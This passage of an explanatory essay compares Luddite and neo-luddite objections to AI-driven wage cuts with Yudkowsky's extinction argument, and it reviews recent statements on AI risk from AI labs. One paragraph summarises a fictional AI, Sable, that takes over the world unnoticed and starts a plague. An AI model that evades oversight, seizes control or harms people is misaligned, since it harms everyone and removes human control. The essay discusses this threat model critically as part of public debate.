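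The cloth workers used machines every day, often in their own homes. They objected to certain machines that factory owners used to cut wages and replace skilled adults with cheaper workers, including children. One was the wide frame, which produced cloth that a less skilled worker could cut and stitch into stockings. Good stockings were knitted in one piece, but these had a seam that soon came apart. The workers first asked Parliament for help, including a minimum wage. Parliament refused and also scrapped the old rules of the trade.

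They then wrote to factory owners in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice. They told each owner how many of "the obnoxious machines" he had and set a date for taking them down. Many owners complied. If one didn't, the luddites broke in at night and smashed those machines with a sledgehammer, leaving the others alone. This is the best evidence for Merchant's reading, since people who hated all technology would probably not have been so selective. The government made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent tens of thousands of soldiers, and by 1813 the rising was mostly over.

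Merchant's short definition of luddism is "questioning who machinery serves". Neo-luddites ask the same question today and claim the right to refuse a technology if the answer is bad. The idea has become fairly respectable. *We Should All Be Luddites*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, applies it to AI in classrooms and newsrooms, and The Nation's *The Luddite Club Is for Everyone* (2026) describes how a high school club grew into an international movement.

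In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a July 2026 podcast (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant described what workers had told him about AI. For instance, an agency now runs a text through an AI and pays a translator less to correct the result, on the grounds that correcting takes less skill than translating. Managers can also imply that anyone who asks for a raise might be replaced. Merchant has heard from hundreds of workers, but he collects their stories for a series called "AI Killed My Job" and admits that they are a self-selecting group. Their accounts show how the harm happens but are weak evidence of how common it is.

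Merchant's interviewer, Jon Bateman, objected that travellers like cheap translation, just as most people liked cheap clothes, and that it's hard to imagine cloth-making staying in cottages for ever. Merchant replied that England had other options besides cottage work and the factories it got. Parliament could have allowed the machines and taxed their output to support displaced workers, as people proposed at the time. He wants workers to have a democratic say in how employers introduce AI. When Bateman asked for cases where this had worked, Merchant mentioned unions and the American car factories of 60 or 70 years ago, but conceded that most of industrial history shows the opposite.

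Hilton has been drawn to both kinds of fear. In the episode notes to Podot's *The Ned Ludd Radio Hour*, which don't mention Lamont's article, he separates the fear that AI will cause human extinction from the fear that it "might render me redundant". In an earlier note he wrote that the whole podcast had, to some extent, been about how to stop changes in the world of work from penalising the poorest. By May 2025 he felt he had been "radicalised", but he wanted technology to take a different direction. He was also interested in what the luddites had done for labour laws and trade unions.

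### Do they belong in one article?

The Guardian grouped Yudkowsky with the neo-luddites in its headline, but Lamont distinguished him from them in the article. He wrote that neo-luddites "tend to focus on ground-level concerns", especially employment, while Yudkowsky looks at the biggest threats imaginable.

Yudkowsky and the neo-luddites both reject the idea that a technology must arrive just because a company can build it, and neither opposes technology in general. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence himself, and in TIME he briefly considered exempting AIs trained only for biology. Both also think AI companies are imposing enormous changes on people who never agreed to them.

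Yudkowsky and the neo-luddites mostly want different remedies. If the staff of an AI company bought it, paid every artist whose work they used and shared the profits fairly, Merchant would have little left to object to. Yudkowsky would still object just as strongly if they went on to train a superintelligence, because he thinks it would kill everyone, including the staff. If every government adopted his ban and never broke it, he would be overjoyed, but the translator would still be correcting machine output at the lower rate, since the models that took her work already exist.

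Yudkowsky's and Merchant's arguments also depend on different claims about AI. Yudkowsky's fails if AI never becomes much more capable than people. Merchant's would still hold, because an employer can use a mediocre machine to cut wages, as the owners of wide frames did. Ofqual's formula used only simple arithmetic, yet pupils lost their university places because of it. Evidence that AI is improving quickly therefore helps Yudkowsky's case much more than Merchant's. The two also want opposite things from the state, in a way. Soldiers protected machines from the luddites, whereas Yudkowsky wants governments to attack machines from the air.

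A reader of Lamont's article gains a sense of how wide the distrust of AI is, and learns that someone can oppose it without believing in the apocalypse. The cost is that a forecast of universal death makes everything next to it look small. HOLO's note on the article is entirely about Yudkowsky, and The Digital Speaker's summary starts with him. On Slashdot, though, many of the commenters ignored him and argued about capitalism, automation and who would own the machines. (One wondered whether the luddite with the radio show had a podcast too.)

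The extracts on Slashdot also leave out part of Yudkowsky's argument. They include his conclusion, his grey polo shirt and his image of an alien civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster than people, but they don't explain why an AI would want anything that people don't. Readers who see only his conclusion can accept or ridicule it, but they can't tell which step of his argument they disagree with. The luddite argument is easier to convey in a quotation or two because it relies on the idea of a boss, which readers already understand.

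### The forecast in December 2026

Counting from publication, the two-year low end of Yudkowsky's range passed in February 2026. Five years will have passed in February 2029 and ten in February 2034. The interview must have taken place somewhat earlier. The forecast has therefore not been proved wrong, but it has not gained much support either, and "could be" two years was never a firm prediction. MIRI has stated its own view more loosely, saying that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

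The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world almost unnoticed. The story begins in the near future, so readers can already compare parts of it with actual events. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI even after Sable starts a plague. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an illustration, but Kraus finds it implausible that people would be so oblivious.

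AI developers are well aware of the risk, and some now talk rather like Yudkowsky. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*, in September 2026, that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. His estimate is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but it is still a higher risk than most people would accept to board a plane.

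In November, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go beyond each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. These limits could rise over time, unlike the ceiling on computing power that Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, which would only be lowered.
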